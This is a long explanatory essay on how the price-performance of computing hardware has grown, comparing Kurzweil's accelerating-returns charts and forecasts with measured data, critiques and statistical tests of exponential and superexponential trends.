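# Computing price-performance since 2005, measured against Kurzweil's accelerating-returns charts

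## Price-performance, doubling times and the end of rising clock speeds

The price-performance of computing hardware is the number of operations per second that one dollar of it buys. A $2,000 machine that performs 4 trillion operations per second provides 2 billion operations per second per dollar. Most users care more about this ratio than about raw speed, since it determines how much computation they can afford. *The Future of Computing Performance* (US National Research Council, 2011, edited by Samuel Fuller and Lynette Millett) says that when engineers talk of scaling performance, they implicitly mean raising "the computing performance that we can buy for each dollar we spend".

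Computing price-performance grew very fast for decades. The National Research Council committee estimated that individual processors became about 10,000 times faster over the last two decades of the 20th century, with no substantial increase in cost or power consumption. In charts by the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, calculations per second per dollar rise at an increasing rate for a century. Around 2004–2005, though, the long, steady rise in processor clock speeds ended. Several groups have since measured whether growth in price-performance slowed too, and their answers differ, partly because they do not all measure the same ratio.

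### What goes into the ratio

Older measurements count instructions, usually in millions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one elementary command to a processor, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a value from memory. The amount of work an instruction does varies between machines. The National Research Council committee pointed out that some instructions on Intel's x86 processors do more work than those on the simpler ARM processors in mobile phones. Newer measurements mostly count floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), meaning arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s suits scientific simulation and machine learning, which consist largely of such arithmetic, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a computer opens a spreadsheet.

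Floating-point numbers come in several sizes, from FP64, which stores each number in 64 bits, down through FP32, FP16 and FP8 to FP4. Arithmetic with fewer bits takes less computation but is less exact, so a chip's speed depends on which format it uses. On recent datacenter chips from Nvidia, the dominant maker of graphics processors, halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). FP64 is slower than FP32 by a factor of roughly 16 or more, since AI work seldom needs it. The highest speeds come from tensor units, parts of the chip that do only the multiply-and-add steps of matrix arithmetic.

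The choice of number format can change a measured growth rate considerably, so some comparisons use bit-weighted performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 100 trillion FP16 or 200 trillion FP8 operations per second scores 1,600 trillion bits per second in both formats, so switching to shorter numbers does not raise its score. The correction is imperfect because the score can still depend on the format. For Nvidia's B300 of 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues give 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 14,000 trillion in FP4, which works out to 36,000 and 56,000 trillion bits per second.

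Most published speeds are peak speeds, calculated by multiplying out a chip's specifications. *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, calculates the peak for Nvidia's K40m. The chip has 15 blocks of 64 FP64 units, and each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. At 745 million ticks per second, that makes 1.43 trillion operations per second. Real programs rarely reach their chip's peak speed. IBM's Power7 could in principle complete six instructions per tick, and Intel's Pentium could complete four, but the National Research Council committee wrote that chips of this kind averaged slightly more than one on many programs. Much of the loss comes from waiting for data, since fetching a value from main memory took over 100 ticks on most computers of the time.

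A benchmark, a fixed set of programs that testers time on each machine, comes closer to measuring useful speed. The National Research Council committee much preferred benchmarks to the peak rate, which it said "gives a computer's speed when it is doing nothing". But no single benchmark covers every chip over a long period, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak speeds for the whole period from 2007 to 2025. Peak speeds distort estimates of growth only a little as long as the gap between peak and attained speed stays about the same, but they exaggerate progress if the gap widens.

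Price is also hard to measure. The launch price, which the maker announces at release, is a single fixed number and usually easy to find, but it does not reflect later discounts or shortages. The selling price is what a chip sells for at a given time. AI Impacts considered selling prices a better record of what buyers pay, because chips often get cheaper after release and an older one can become the best value. But the shop listings in its data did not show how many units a seller had at a given price, or what companies pay when they buy in bulk. Neither kind of price includes electricity.

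Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. AI Impacts converted its prices to 2019 dollars with the consumer price index, while Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust theirs. If operations per current dollar grow 20% a year and general prices rise 3% a year, operations per constant dollar grow 23.6% a year. The doubling time is then 3.3 years instead of 3.8 for the same hardware.

Researchers must also choose which hardware to include. A best-value series keeps only the hardware with the most operations per dollar at each date, and a top-performance series keeps only the fastest chip of each year, whatever it cost. Economists also use quality-adjusted price indexes, which remove the part of a price change that is due to a better product. If a new processor costs the same as the old one and is 25% faster, such an index records a 20% fall in price, because the buyer pays 20% less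 for each unit of speed.

### Doubling times and tenfold times

Some authors report how long price-performance takes to double, others how long it takes to grow tenfold, and others a yearly percentage. For steady growth these figures convert into one another. If the doubling time is D years, price-performance after t years is 2^(t/D) times its starting value. This reaches 10 when t is 3.32 times D, so

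doubling time = 0.301 × tenfold time,

where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). The National Research Council committee, for example, found that by some metrics computer performance had grown tenfold every 5 years over two decades. That is a doubling time of 1.5 years, and four tenfold steps in 20 years give the 10,000-fold gain above.

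Small differences in doubling time compound into very large ones. The table follows three rates over 20 years.

| Time to grow tenfold | Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.2 years | 78% | 100,000 times |
| 8.3 years | 2.5 years | 32% | 256 times |
| 12 years | 3.6 years | 21% | about 46 times |

Over 20 years, computing price-performance grows 100,000-fold at the fastest rate (five tenfold increases), 256-fold at the middle rate (eight doublings) and about 46-fold at the slowest (one and two-thirds tenfold increases). The fastest and slowest doubling times differ by a factor of three, yet by then a dollar buys over 2,000 times as much computing at the fastest rate as at the slowest.

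Some studies report the inverse ratio, dollars per FLOP/s, which falls by a different percentage than FLOP/s per dollar rises. A 20% annual fall in the price per FLOP/s means 25% more FLOP/s per dollar each year, and a 50% annual fall means a doubling.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate a growth rate from scattered data by fitting a straight line to the natural logarithm of the values against time. If the line's slope is β, the doubling time is ln 2 / β. The method assumes a constant rate for the whole period, so a line fitted to data from 1995 to 2015 would average over any break in 2005 and could hide it. On a logarithmic chart, a constant doubling time produces a straight line. If growth is double exponential, as Kurzweil claims, the percentage growth rate rises, doubling times shorten and the line bends upward.

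### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock is a timing signal that coordinates its parts. A processor's speed on a single stream of instructions is its clock rate times the number of instructions it completes per tick. According to the National Research Council committee, early computers had clock rates of tens of kilohertz (thousands of ticks per second), and by 2011 new microprocessors routinely ran at about 3 gigahertz (billions of ticks per second). For microprocessors alone, the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy (2019) reported that clock rates rose from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz.

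The National Research Council committee dated the slowdown in processor performance to around 2004. It wrote that performance grew about 100-fold per decade before then and only about twofold per decade afterwards, so the doubling time lengthened from 1.5 years to 10. The committee's chart used clock rate as the measure of performance, but the hundredfold figure looks too high for clocks alone, because Hennessy's range for clock rates spans a factor of about 1,300 over some four decades. The figure better fits the committee's benchmark data, which also reflect the growing amount of work done per clock tick. The committee's figure for the years after 2004 has held up. According to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022), processors already ran at 3 gigahertz in 2008 and still ran at only 5 to 6 gigahertz in 2022, so clock rates at most doubled in about 14 years.

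The earlier rise in clock speeds depended on Dennard scaling, a property of transistors that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4, the typical step between generations, and lowers the voltage by the same factor, each transistor takes up half the area. Twice as many then fit on the chip, and each switches 1.4 times as fast, so the clock can speed up by the same factor. The energy of one switch is proportional to the circuit's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the squared voltage by 1.4 × 1.4, so the energy falls by a factor of about 2.7. Twice as many transistors, switching 1.4 times as often at 1/2.7 of the energy, draw the same total power as before, so the chip runs no hotter.

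In practice chips ran hotter, because designers raised clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling allowed. They did this by cutting the work done in each clock cycle. A National Research Council committee found that a cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 in 2003–2004. Voltage also fell too slowly, by about 15% per generation instead of the required 30%, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018). That shortfall alone multiplies the heat per unit of area by about 1.5 each generation. Power per chip rose towards 130 watts, which the committee took as the physical limit of air cooling.

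Lowering the voltage further would have relieved the problem, but leakage current prevented it. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. Its speed depends on the difference between the supply voltage and the threshold, so a designer who lowers the supply voltage must also lower the threshold or accept a slower chip. Each 100-millivolt cut in the threshold raises leakage about tenfold. Thresholds started at around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible, so designers could lower them for many years with almost no penalty. By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, leakage had become a noticeable share of total power, and both voltages began to fall much more slowly.

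Now that the voltage no longer falls, shrinking a transistor by a factor of 1.4 cuts its switching energy only by the same factor. A full chip with twice the transistors and a clock 1.4 times as fast would draw twice the power. To stay within the old power budget, a designer can run only half the chip at the faster clock, for a gain of 1.4 times where Dennard scaling gave nearly three. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes the decision to a "power wall" near 4 gigahertz.

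### More transistors, working in parallel

After clock speeds stalled, the number of transistors per chip kept growing. It had doubled every 1.5 to 2 years under Moore's law, the trend Gordon Moore projected in 1965. If a manufacturer can fit twice as many transistors on a chip for the same price, it can fit two processors instead of one, which doubles peak operations per dollar at the same clock speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* treats clock speed as a trend that broke in 2004 and computations per dollar as one that had not broken when the survey was written.

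Chip makers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip because a single large processor had become a wasteful way to use transistors. By Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb at Intel, doubling the transistors in a single processor makes it only about 50% faster. Larger processors also use more energy per instruction. After adjusting for improvements in manufacturing, a National Research Council committee found that Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as its older i486 but drew 23 times the power, so it used roughly 4 times the energy per instruction. Several simpler cores avoid much of this waste. Commercial chips typically had a single core until the end of the 1990s. The first multicore chips had two, and some now have dozens, according to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024).

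Graphics processing units (GPUs) take the same idea much further. Their designers first built them to compute millions of pixels at once, where total throughput matters more than the delay on any single pixel. *Recent progress and challenges in exploiting graphics processors in computational fluid dynamics* (2013) reports that the newest GPUs had more than ten times the peak FLOP/s of ordinary multicore processors. Nvidia released its first datacenter GPU design in 2006 and added tensor units in 2017, each of which could do 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick in the first version. GPUs are still limited by power, and part of their gain in speed per chip came from using more of it. Del Sozzo and colleagues list about 171 watts for Nvidia's C870 of 2007 and 1,100 watts for the B300.

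Parallel hardware speeds up only work that programmers can split into pieces. Under Amdahl's law, if a share P of a program's running time can be spread over N processors, the whole program runs 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N) times as fast. If P is 80%, the speed-up cannot exceed fivefold, however many processors are used. With P at 95%, a thousand processors make the program just under 20 times as fast, although their combined peak performance is a thousand times that of one processor. Matrix arithmetic, the core of machine learning, splits up very well, but most of the software in use when the National Research Council committee reported did not. Developers had found reasonable uses for two or even four cores by running separate tasks on each, but had mostly not split the individual tasks.

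## Kurzweil's charts of computing per dollar

Ray Kurzweil expected price-performance to keep growing even if clock speed, or any other single way of making computers faster, stopped improving. He argued that the growth had already continued through four changes of technology, from mechanical calculators to electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the chips that Moore's law describes. He supported this argument with a chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) extended the trend through the twenty-first century, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) included new charts. He finished all three works before there was data on what followed the clock-speed stall.

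In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits, and a new technology takes over. Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would come next. His theory is hard to test over a short period because a decade of slow growth could be the flat top of one S-curve. Only a longer slowdown would count clearly against it.

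### How Kurzweil built the charts

The 1999 chart covers 1900 to 1998 and shows calculations per second per $1,000 on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines: five mechanical, three with relays, eleven with vacuum tubes, twelve with separate transistors and eighteen with integrated circuits. For the 2001 essay, he gave their prices in constant dollars.

Kurzweil called the machines "notable" in the book and "famous" in the essay, but a famous machine is not necessarily good value for money. The list for 1977 includes both the Cray-1, a supercomputer, and the Apple II, a home computer, so the series tracks neither the best value nor the highest performance. The earliest point, dated 1900, is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never completed. After 1980 every machine is a workstation or a personal computer, so part of the later rise may come from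 the switch from large, specially built machines to cheap mass-produced ones.

The chart also has few points in the years that matter most for judging acceleration. It includes no machine between 1987 and 1993, and the last three are Pentium personal computers from 1993, 1996 and 1998. On this chart, the claim that price-performance was doubling every year by the end of the century depends heavily on those three.

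*Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, Kurzweil's source list for the chart on page 67 of his 2005 book, includes online timelines of computer history, a 1996 article in *BYTE* magazine and a 1961 history of the US Army's computers. It also includes a data file and a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose figures other researchers have reused. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the list for the chart on page 70, has the same entries, although that chart extends another hundred years by extrapolation.

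To compare such different machines, Kurzweil used "calculations per second" in the 1999 book and "instructions per second" in the 2001 essay. Neither unit fits the oldest machines well. The tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 US census could only count. In a government test in 1889, it processed 10,491 cards in 5 hours and 28 minutes, or about one card every two seconds. Counting each card as one calculation gives a much lower speed than counting every dial that the card moved forward. Prices raise a similar problem. The British government built Colossus, the codebreaking computer on the 1999 list, for its own secret use, so the machine had a cost but no market price. A Cray-1 cost far more than $1,000, so nobody could buy just $1,000 worth of one.

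### The upward bend

In 1999 Kurzweil fitted a fourth-order polynomial, which can bend several times, to the points on his logarithmic chart. The resulting curve bent slightly upward but was close to a straight line, which would mean a constant doubling time. Ka-Ping Yee redrew the chart from the book's data for a talk, and noted in *Progress in Computational Power* that the best fit still curves slightly upward and a straight line does not work.

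Kurzweil described the bend as a doubling time that fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year at the end of the century. He repeated these figures in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*. He did not at first insist that the acceleration would continue. In the 1999 book he suggested that it might come from two ordinary exponential trends, one in the speed of transistors and one in the number that fit on a chip. Early computers gained mostly from the extra speed. In the 1990s, processors also began to use the extra transistors to work on several instructions at once. If speed and density each double every two years, a processor that benefits from both becomes four times as powerful in two years, or twice as powerful each year. The doubling time would then shorten to one year and stay there.

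Kurzweil assumed that new kinds of circuits would keep both trends going. If the gains in speed end, as they did around 2004, but the other trend continues, the same arithmetic gives a doubling time of two years again.

By 2001 he had a stronger theory, double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In its simplest form the theory has two assumptions. The power of computing per unit cost, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. Knowledge in turn accumulates at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers to design the next ones. With constants c₁ and c₂,

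V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t).

That is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To get acceleration, Kurzweil added spending on computation, N, which he assumed to grow exponentially as N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)),

an exponential inside an exponential. This is the derivation in the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). The 2001 version contains a slip. Its final expression raises one exponential in t to a power proportional to t. By the ordinary rules of exponents, that gives an exponent proportional to t². The growth rate then rises by the same amount every year, not by the same percentage, so growth is faster than exponential but not double exponential.

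Kurzweil then fitted a curve to the machines. With S as calculations per second per $1,000, it is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

The table evaluates this formula at several dates. Its doubling times come from the slope of the curve in each year.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
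| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2005 | 49 billion | 1.1 years |
| 2023 | 11 million billion | 0.9 years |

The curve's average doubling times, 2.8 years over 1910–1950 and 2.0 years over 1950–1966, agree well with Kurzweil's figures for those periods. But he said around 2000 that price-performance was already doubling every year, and his own formula does not give a one-year doubling time until about 2015.

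Kurzweil's equations also fit the curve badly. They make the growth rate of price-performance equal to c₁c₂N, where N is spending on computation, so the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. The fitted growth rate rises only 3.6-fold from 1900 to 2005, so spending should have risen 3.6-fold too. The 2005 appendix puts spending at about $1 trillion a year, which implies some $280 billion a year in 1900, when the world had little more than adding machines and tabulators. The fitted formula may still describe the data, but Kurzweil's equations do not explain the formula, and they give no independent reason to expect the bend to continue.

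### What $1,000 would buy

Kurzweil's forecasts compare computers with the human brain. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The table gives his main forecasts for $1,000 of computing, with key phrases quoted. The 1999 forecasts come from the section of the book's chapter 6 on the hardware capacity of the brain, the 2001 forecasts from the essay's section on the growth of computation, and the 2005 forecasts from page 494.

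| Published | What $1,000 would buy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | "the computing speed and capacity of the human brain" | around 2020 |
| 1999 | "the brain power of a small village" | 2030 |
| 1999 | "the entire population of the United States" | 2048 |
| 1999 | "a trillion human brains" | 2060 |
| 2001 | "one Human Brain capability (2 * 10^16 cps)" | around 2023 |
| 2001 | "a village of human brains (around a thousand)" | 2030 |
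| 2001 | "one Human Race capability (2 * 10^26 cps)" | around 2049 |
| 2001 | "the processing power of all human brains on Earth" | 2050 |
| 2005 | "one human brain capability (10^16 cps)" | around 2023 |
| 2005 | "one human race capability (10^26 cps)" | around 2049 |

Here "cps" means calculations per second. In 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil also forecast that one cent would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2037. In 2001 he forecast that one cent would buy the capacity of the whole human race around 2059.

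Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts assume that computing per dollar doubles every year, rather than following the double exponential. He started from $2,000 of specialised chips for neural networks (programs loosely modelled on the brain), which could do about 2 billion connection calculations per second in 1997. After 23 doublings, this reaches about 1.7 × 10^16 in 2020, close to his figure for the brain. Ten more doublings give a thousand brains by 2030, and forty give a trillion by 2060. The calculation switches from $2,000 to $1,000 without adjustment, but at that pace the error changes the dates by only a year. He gave 2025 as the date for an ordinary personal computer to match the brain, because general-purpose computing is more expensive.

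The dates of 2023 and 2049 come from the fitted curve instead. In the same essay, Kurzweil repeated that personal computers would match the brain by around 2020, but on his curve $1,000 buys only about a seventeenth of a brain's computing power in that year.

Kurzweil noted that even very large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move his dates by only a few years, and his formula supports this. He halved the estimate between 2001 and 2005, but the year in which $1,000 would buy that much computing stayed at 2023. The 2005 appendix also gives an estimate of 10^19 calculations per second for simulating every neuron in detail. That is a thousand times higher, and on his curve $1,000 buys that much around 2031.

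The forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time. The curve's average doubling time for 1966–2000 was about 1.5 years. If price-performance had kept doubling at that rate from the curve's 2000 level, it would have reached 10^16 around 2033, ten years later than forecast. In 2023 it would have been 10^14, a hundredth of the forecast.

In a note in his 2001 essay, Kurzweil explained that his figures from 2000 onwards assume neural-network calculations, which he thought at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. His curve has no jump at 2000, so if the note means what it appears to mean, the curve switches to an easier unit that year without showing the change. Measured in conventional calculations, the forecast for 2023 would then be about 10^14, the same level that a constant 1.5-year doubling produces. Comparing the forecast with real hardware therefore depends heavily on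 which kind of calculation one counts.

### What a chart of a whole century can show

On Kurzweil's curve, price-performance rises by 14.4 powers of ten between 1900 and 2000, an average doubling time of 2.1 years. If he overstated that rise tenfold because of bad prices or an awkward unit, the average becomes 2.2 years. Even with rough data, the logarithmic chart can therefore support the claim that growth began long before the integrated circuit and continued through several technologies.

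Kurzweil's charts are poor evidence about a single decade. In ten years, price-performance grows about 100-fold if it doubles every 1.5 years and about tenfold if it doubles every 3 years, a difference of one power of ten. That difference is about 1 centimetre on a chart 15 centimetres high that covers the twentieth century. Kurzweil's formula rises by more than 63 powers of ten from 1900 to 2100, so on a chart of the same height that covers both centuries, the difference is a little over 2 millimetres.

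Scatter makes the change even harder to see. When the chart mixes expensive and cheap machines, the next point can land well above or below the line without any change in the trend. A reader would need several more points on the new, shallower path to see the bend clearly, and a curve fitted to the whole century would smooth out much of it. Kurzweil claimed that growth accelerated over the 1990s, when the curve's doubling time falls from 1.4 to 1.2 years. That is an even smaller effect than a change from 1.5 to 3 years, and only three machines in his 1999 list date from that decade.

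### Tuomi's objection

The innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi objected in 2003 that the data do not follow an exponential. In an earlier article, *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, he had argued that the law survived because people kept changing what it meant. Gordon Moore's 1965 claim was that the number of components on the chips with the lowest manufacturing cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips available and expected a doubling every two years. Other people later turned this into a doubling of transistors every 18 months, then of processor power, and in the 1990s of computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi thought this flexibility let supporters choose the data that suited them.

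Tuomi's closest example is Moore's 1975 calculation. Moore found that chips had grown about 20-fold in area since 1959 and that components had become about 32 times as dense, which together account for a 640-fold increase in components per chip. He compared this with a chip of about 64,000 components and credited the missing factor of 100 to clever design. But Moore's most recent data point was a 16,384-bit memory chip, which he plotted at about 32,000 components. That count reduces the missing factor to about 50. Tuomi could not establish which 1975 chip was the most complex, partly because Moore's earlier counts covered all components and later ones covered only transistors. A twofold difference is barely visible on a logarithmic chart.

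*Technological Acceleration* (Emerson, 2003) announced a debate between Kurzweil, Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton at a Stanford conference on accelerating change. Kurzweil had already responded to criticism of Moore's law in his 2001 essay. He agreed that Moore's law was a narrow and temporary trend, but argued that computing speed per unit cost was a better measure because it also captures design improvements, such as memory caches and parallel processing, that transistor counts miss. He also kept the curve, using the same formula and constants in the 2005 appendix as in the 2001 essay.

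That defence answers the complaint about transistor counts. It is weaker for Kurzweil's own chart, because speed per dollar across a century is harder to measure than transistors per chip and leaves even more room for choice. Both men denied that a plain exponential fits the data, Kurzweil because he thought growth was faster. They disagreed about whether the departures from a straight line form a steady upward bend or merely show that no simple law holds. Settling that question takes a statistical test on data that neither man collected.

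### Testing the exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran such a test in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), using a historical database that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. Its six series cover information storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, each measured both directly and per dollar. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. The computing series run from mechanical calculators to supercomputers, in millions of instructions per second, and the prices are in 2004 dollars.

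Following Koh and Magee, they kept only the machines that beat every earlier one on a given measure. For speed per dollar, this gives a series of best-value machines. The rule is much less arbitrary than choosing famous machines, and it does not require data on every computer ever sold. It is weaker at the end of the period, though, because a series of records can never fall, so a slow stretch shows up only as a shortage of new points.

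Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the data, which assumes a constant growth rate and also that each point deviates from the line independently of its neighbours. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. They let nearby points share their deviations, and replaced the straight line with

log y = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt)),

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the slope. As λ approaches zero this becomes the straight line α + βt, so the plain exponential is one case within the family. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If it is negative, growth is faster, and the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years with each year that passes. With λ at −0.02, for example, a doubling time of 3 years in 1900 would fall to 1.6 years by 2000.

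λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the researchers rejected a constant exponential. In this respect, their result supports Kurzweil's reading of the century as a whole over one with a fixed doubling time.

But the formula cannot be exactly right, because a doubling time that keeps shrinking at a steady pace reaches zero at a definite date, when performance would have to be infinite. In the example above, that date is around 2116. Nagy and colleagues estimated the date for each series, but the margins of error were too wide to be useful, and they noted that growth of this kind must break down before then. So they also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials that meet at a break date estimated from the data.

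Nagy and colleagues compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra adjustable number, so lower is better. The two-part exponential scored better than the formula with λ in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than that formula in four. The differences were too small to be conclusive, and the researchers declined to choose a best formula. However, a separate test rejected the single exponential in favour of the two-part one in every series.

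Nagy and colleagues could not tell the faster curves apart because the curves nearly coincide over the years with data and diverge widely only afterward. A century of data that begins with long doubling times and ends with short ones looks much the same whether the change came gradually or in one step. The economist William Nordhaus, whom they cite, thought that computing went through a major break around World War II. If so, price-performance could have doubled at a steady rate since then, without accelerating further. Nagy and colleagues distrusted the two-part curve as a forecast, since a theory that allows one break gives no reason to rule out another.

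Kurzweil's forecasts for the 2020s require the acceleration to have continued, and a single step in the 1940s would not be enough. Koh and Magee's database ends too early to distinguish the two possibilities. They published it in 2006, so its series stop within about two years of the clock-speed stall, just where the curves begin to separate.

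## Long-run compilations of processor data

Whether price-performance growth slowed after 2005 depends on how fast it was before. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four attempts to measure this growth over several decades. The oldest, William Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001), follows the cost of calculation from pencil and paper to the personal computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the second in 2008 to forecast computing costs for a study of brain simulation. For the third, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) extended Koh and Magee's database to 2014. The fourth is a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware that can perform a billion floating-point operations per second (one gigaFLOPS).

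The table gives the years that price-performance took to grow tenfold in each, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Compilation | Unit | Whole period | Latest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | standard operations | 5.3 (1.6), from 1940 | 3.9 (1.2), from 1980 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 (1.7) | 3.5 (1.1) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | 7.7 (2.3) | no estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 5.2 (1.6), from 1940 | 4.0 (1.2), from 2000 |
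| Wikipedia, March 2015 | FLOP/s | 3.9 (1.2), from 1961 | 3.2 (1.0), from 1997 |

AI Impacts concluded that computing per dollar had probably grown tenfold about every 4 years over the last quarter century. Since the 1940s, a tenfold increase had taken roughly 5 years when measured in MIPS and 7.7 years in FLOP/s. In AI Impacts' separate studies of recent hardware, growth in the latest years looked much slower, at 10 to 16 years per tenfold increase.

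### Putting adding machines and microprocessors on one scale

The revised paper by Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, covers 187 devices. Its unit of computer power is the ability to add twenty 32-bit numbers (about nine digits each) in one second. For the oldest machines, addition time is nearly all there is to measure, since commercial calculators before World War II treated multiplication as repeated addition. To compare them with later machines, Nordhaus used a formula by Hans Moravec, whose data Kurzweil also used:

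power = 0.05 × (6 + log₂(memory) + word length) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8).

The numerator estimates how many bits one operation produces. The denominator is the average time per operation for a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. Nordhaus's worked example is a machine with 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory that does 20 million additions a second and multiplies five times more slowly. He gives its power as 1 million units, but the formula as printed yields about 31 million. A missing division by the 32-bit word length would explain the gap. Such a constant doesn't affect growth rates as long as the formula stays the same. Nordhaus calibrated the formula so that a 1970s minicomputer, the VAX 11-780, scores exactly 1 million.

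For machines from World War II to about 1975, he switched to a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. The formula includes time spent on input and output and rises with the square root of memory, so a computer with four times the memory scores twice as high even if its processor is no faster. For later machines he used benchmarks. He rejected plain MIPS because instructions differ so much, and compared using it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute.

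Sandberg and Bostrom used MIPS data from a table by John McCallum. An early copy of the table, *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, begins with the Harvard Mark I at $442,686. Many early customers rented their computers, and for ten of the early machines the listed price is exactly 36 times the monthly rent. Other prices are uncertain too. McCallum lists IBM's 7030 of 1961 at $10.85 million, while Wikipedia lists it at $7.78 million. Nordhaus instead converted purchase prices into a cost per second of use, assuming a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year.

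Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for FLOP/s is based on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations. Its 95% confidence interval is 6.5 to 9.2 years, wider than the 5.3 to 5.9 years for their MIPS figure. AI Impacts still preferred it to the Wikipedia list for the long run, because the list had only two entries from before 1990 and Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds.

### Shared data

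The compilations overlap, so their agreement on about 5 years for MIPS since the 1940s is weaker evidence than it looks. Nordhaus started largely from Moravec's data, as did Koh and Magee, so the first and third series count many of the same machines. AI Impacts thought the other two were more independent but suspected they drew on similar sources. McCallum's table supports that suspicion, since most of its entries up to 1963 cite Knight, whose formula Nordhaus used for the same years.

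Errors can also pass from one compilation to the next. Nordhaus found Moravec's data poorly documented and partly wrong, and set out to check it against original sources such as the technical manuals of the US Army's research laboratory. AI Impacts later recommended that someone check Moravec's figures because so many people reuse them. Nagy and colleagues report that Koh and Magee had wrong data for a large AlphaServer system from 2001, one of the last machines before clock speeds stalled.

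### Slow decades before 2005

None of the long series grew at a steady rate. Nordhaus estimated that computing improved only about tenfold in the century before the break in trend around World War II.

Growth was uneven after the war too. In his 2001 figures, computing per dollar grew 55% a year on average from 1940, but less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year from 1980. Computing per dollar doubles in 2.6 years at 30% and in 1.2 years at 80%. To average 55%, growth in the 1940s and 1950s must have been nearly 60% a year or more.

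Sandberg and Bostrom fitted separate curves to 20-year stretches of their data. The tenfold times clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, and the slowest corresponds to growth of 30% a year, almost the same as Nordhaus's limit for his slow decades. However, Sandberg and Bostrom put the slow period in the 1970s and 1980s, whereas Nordhaus found very fast growth in the 1980s. The 20-year windows blur the timing, which may account for some of the disagreement.

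Part of the slow period also seems to come from a change in how McCallum rated machines. His table lists IBM's 370/165 of 1971 at 3.52 MIPS and the 370/168 of 1973 at only 1.40, although two other performance columns put the 168 about 20% ahead. The earlier rating follows Knight, and the later one uses a scale relative to another IBM mainframe. The same happens between the 370/155 and the 370/158. The switch seems to cut ratings by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

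That is nearly half a power of ten. A series that takes 8.7 years to grow tenfold gains 2.3 powers of ten in 20 years, so adding the loss back would shorten the tenfold time to about 7 years. If Sandberg and Bostrom's copy had the same ratings, growth in their slow period was faster than they thought, but still slow.

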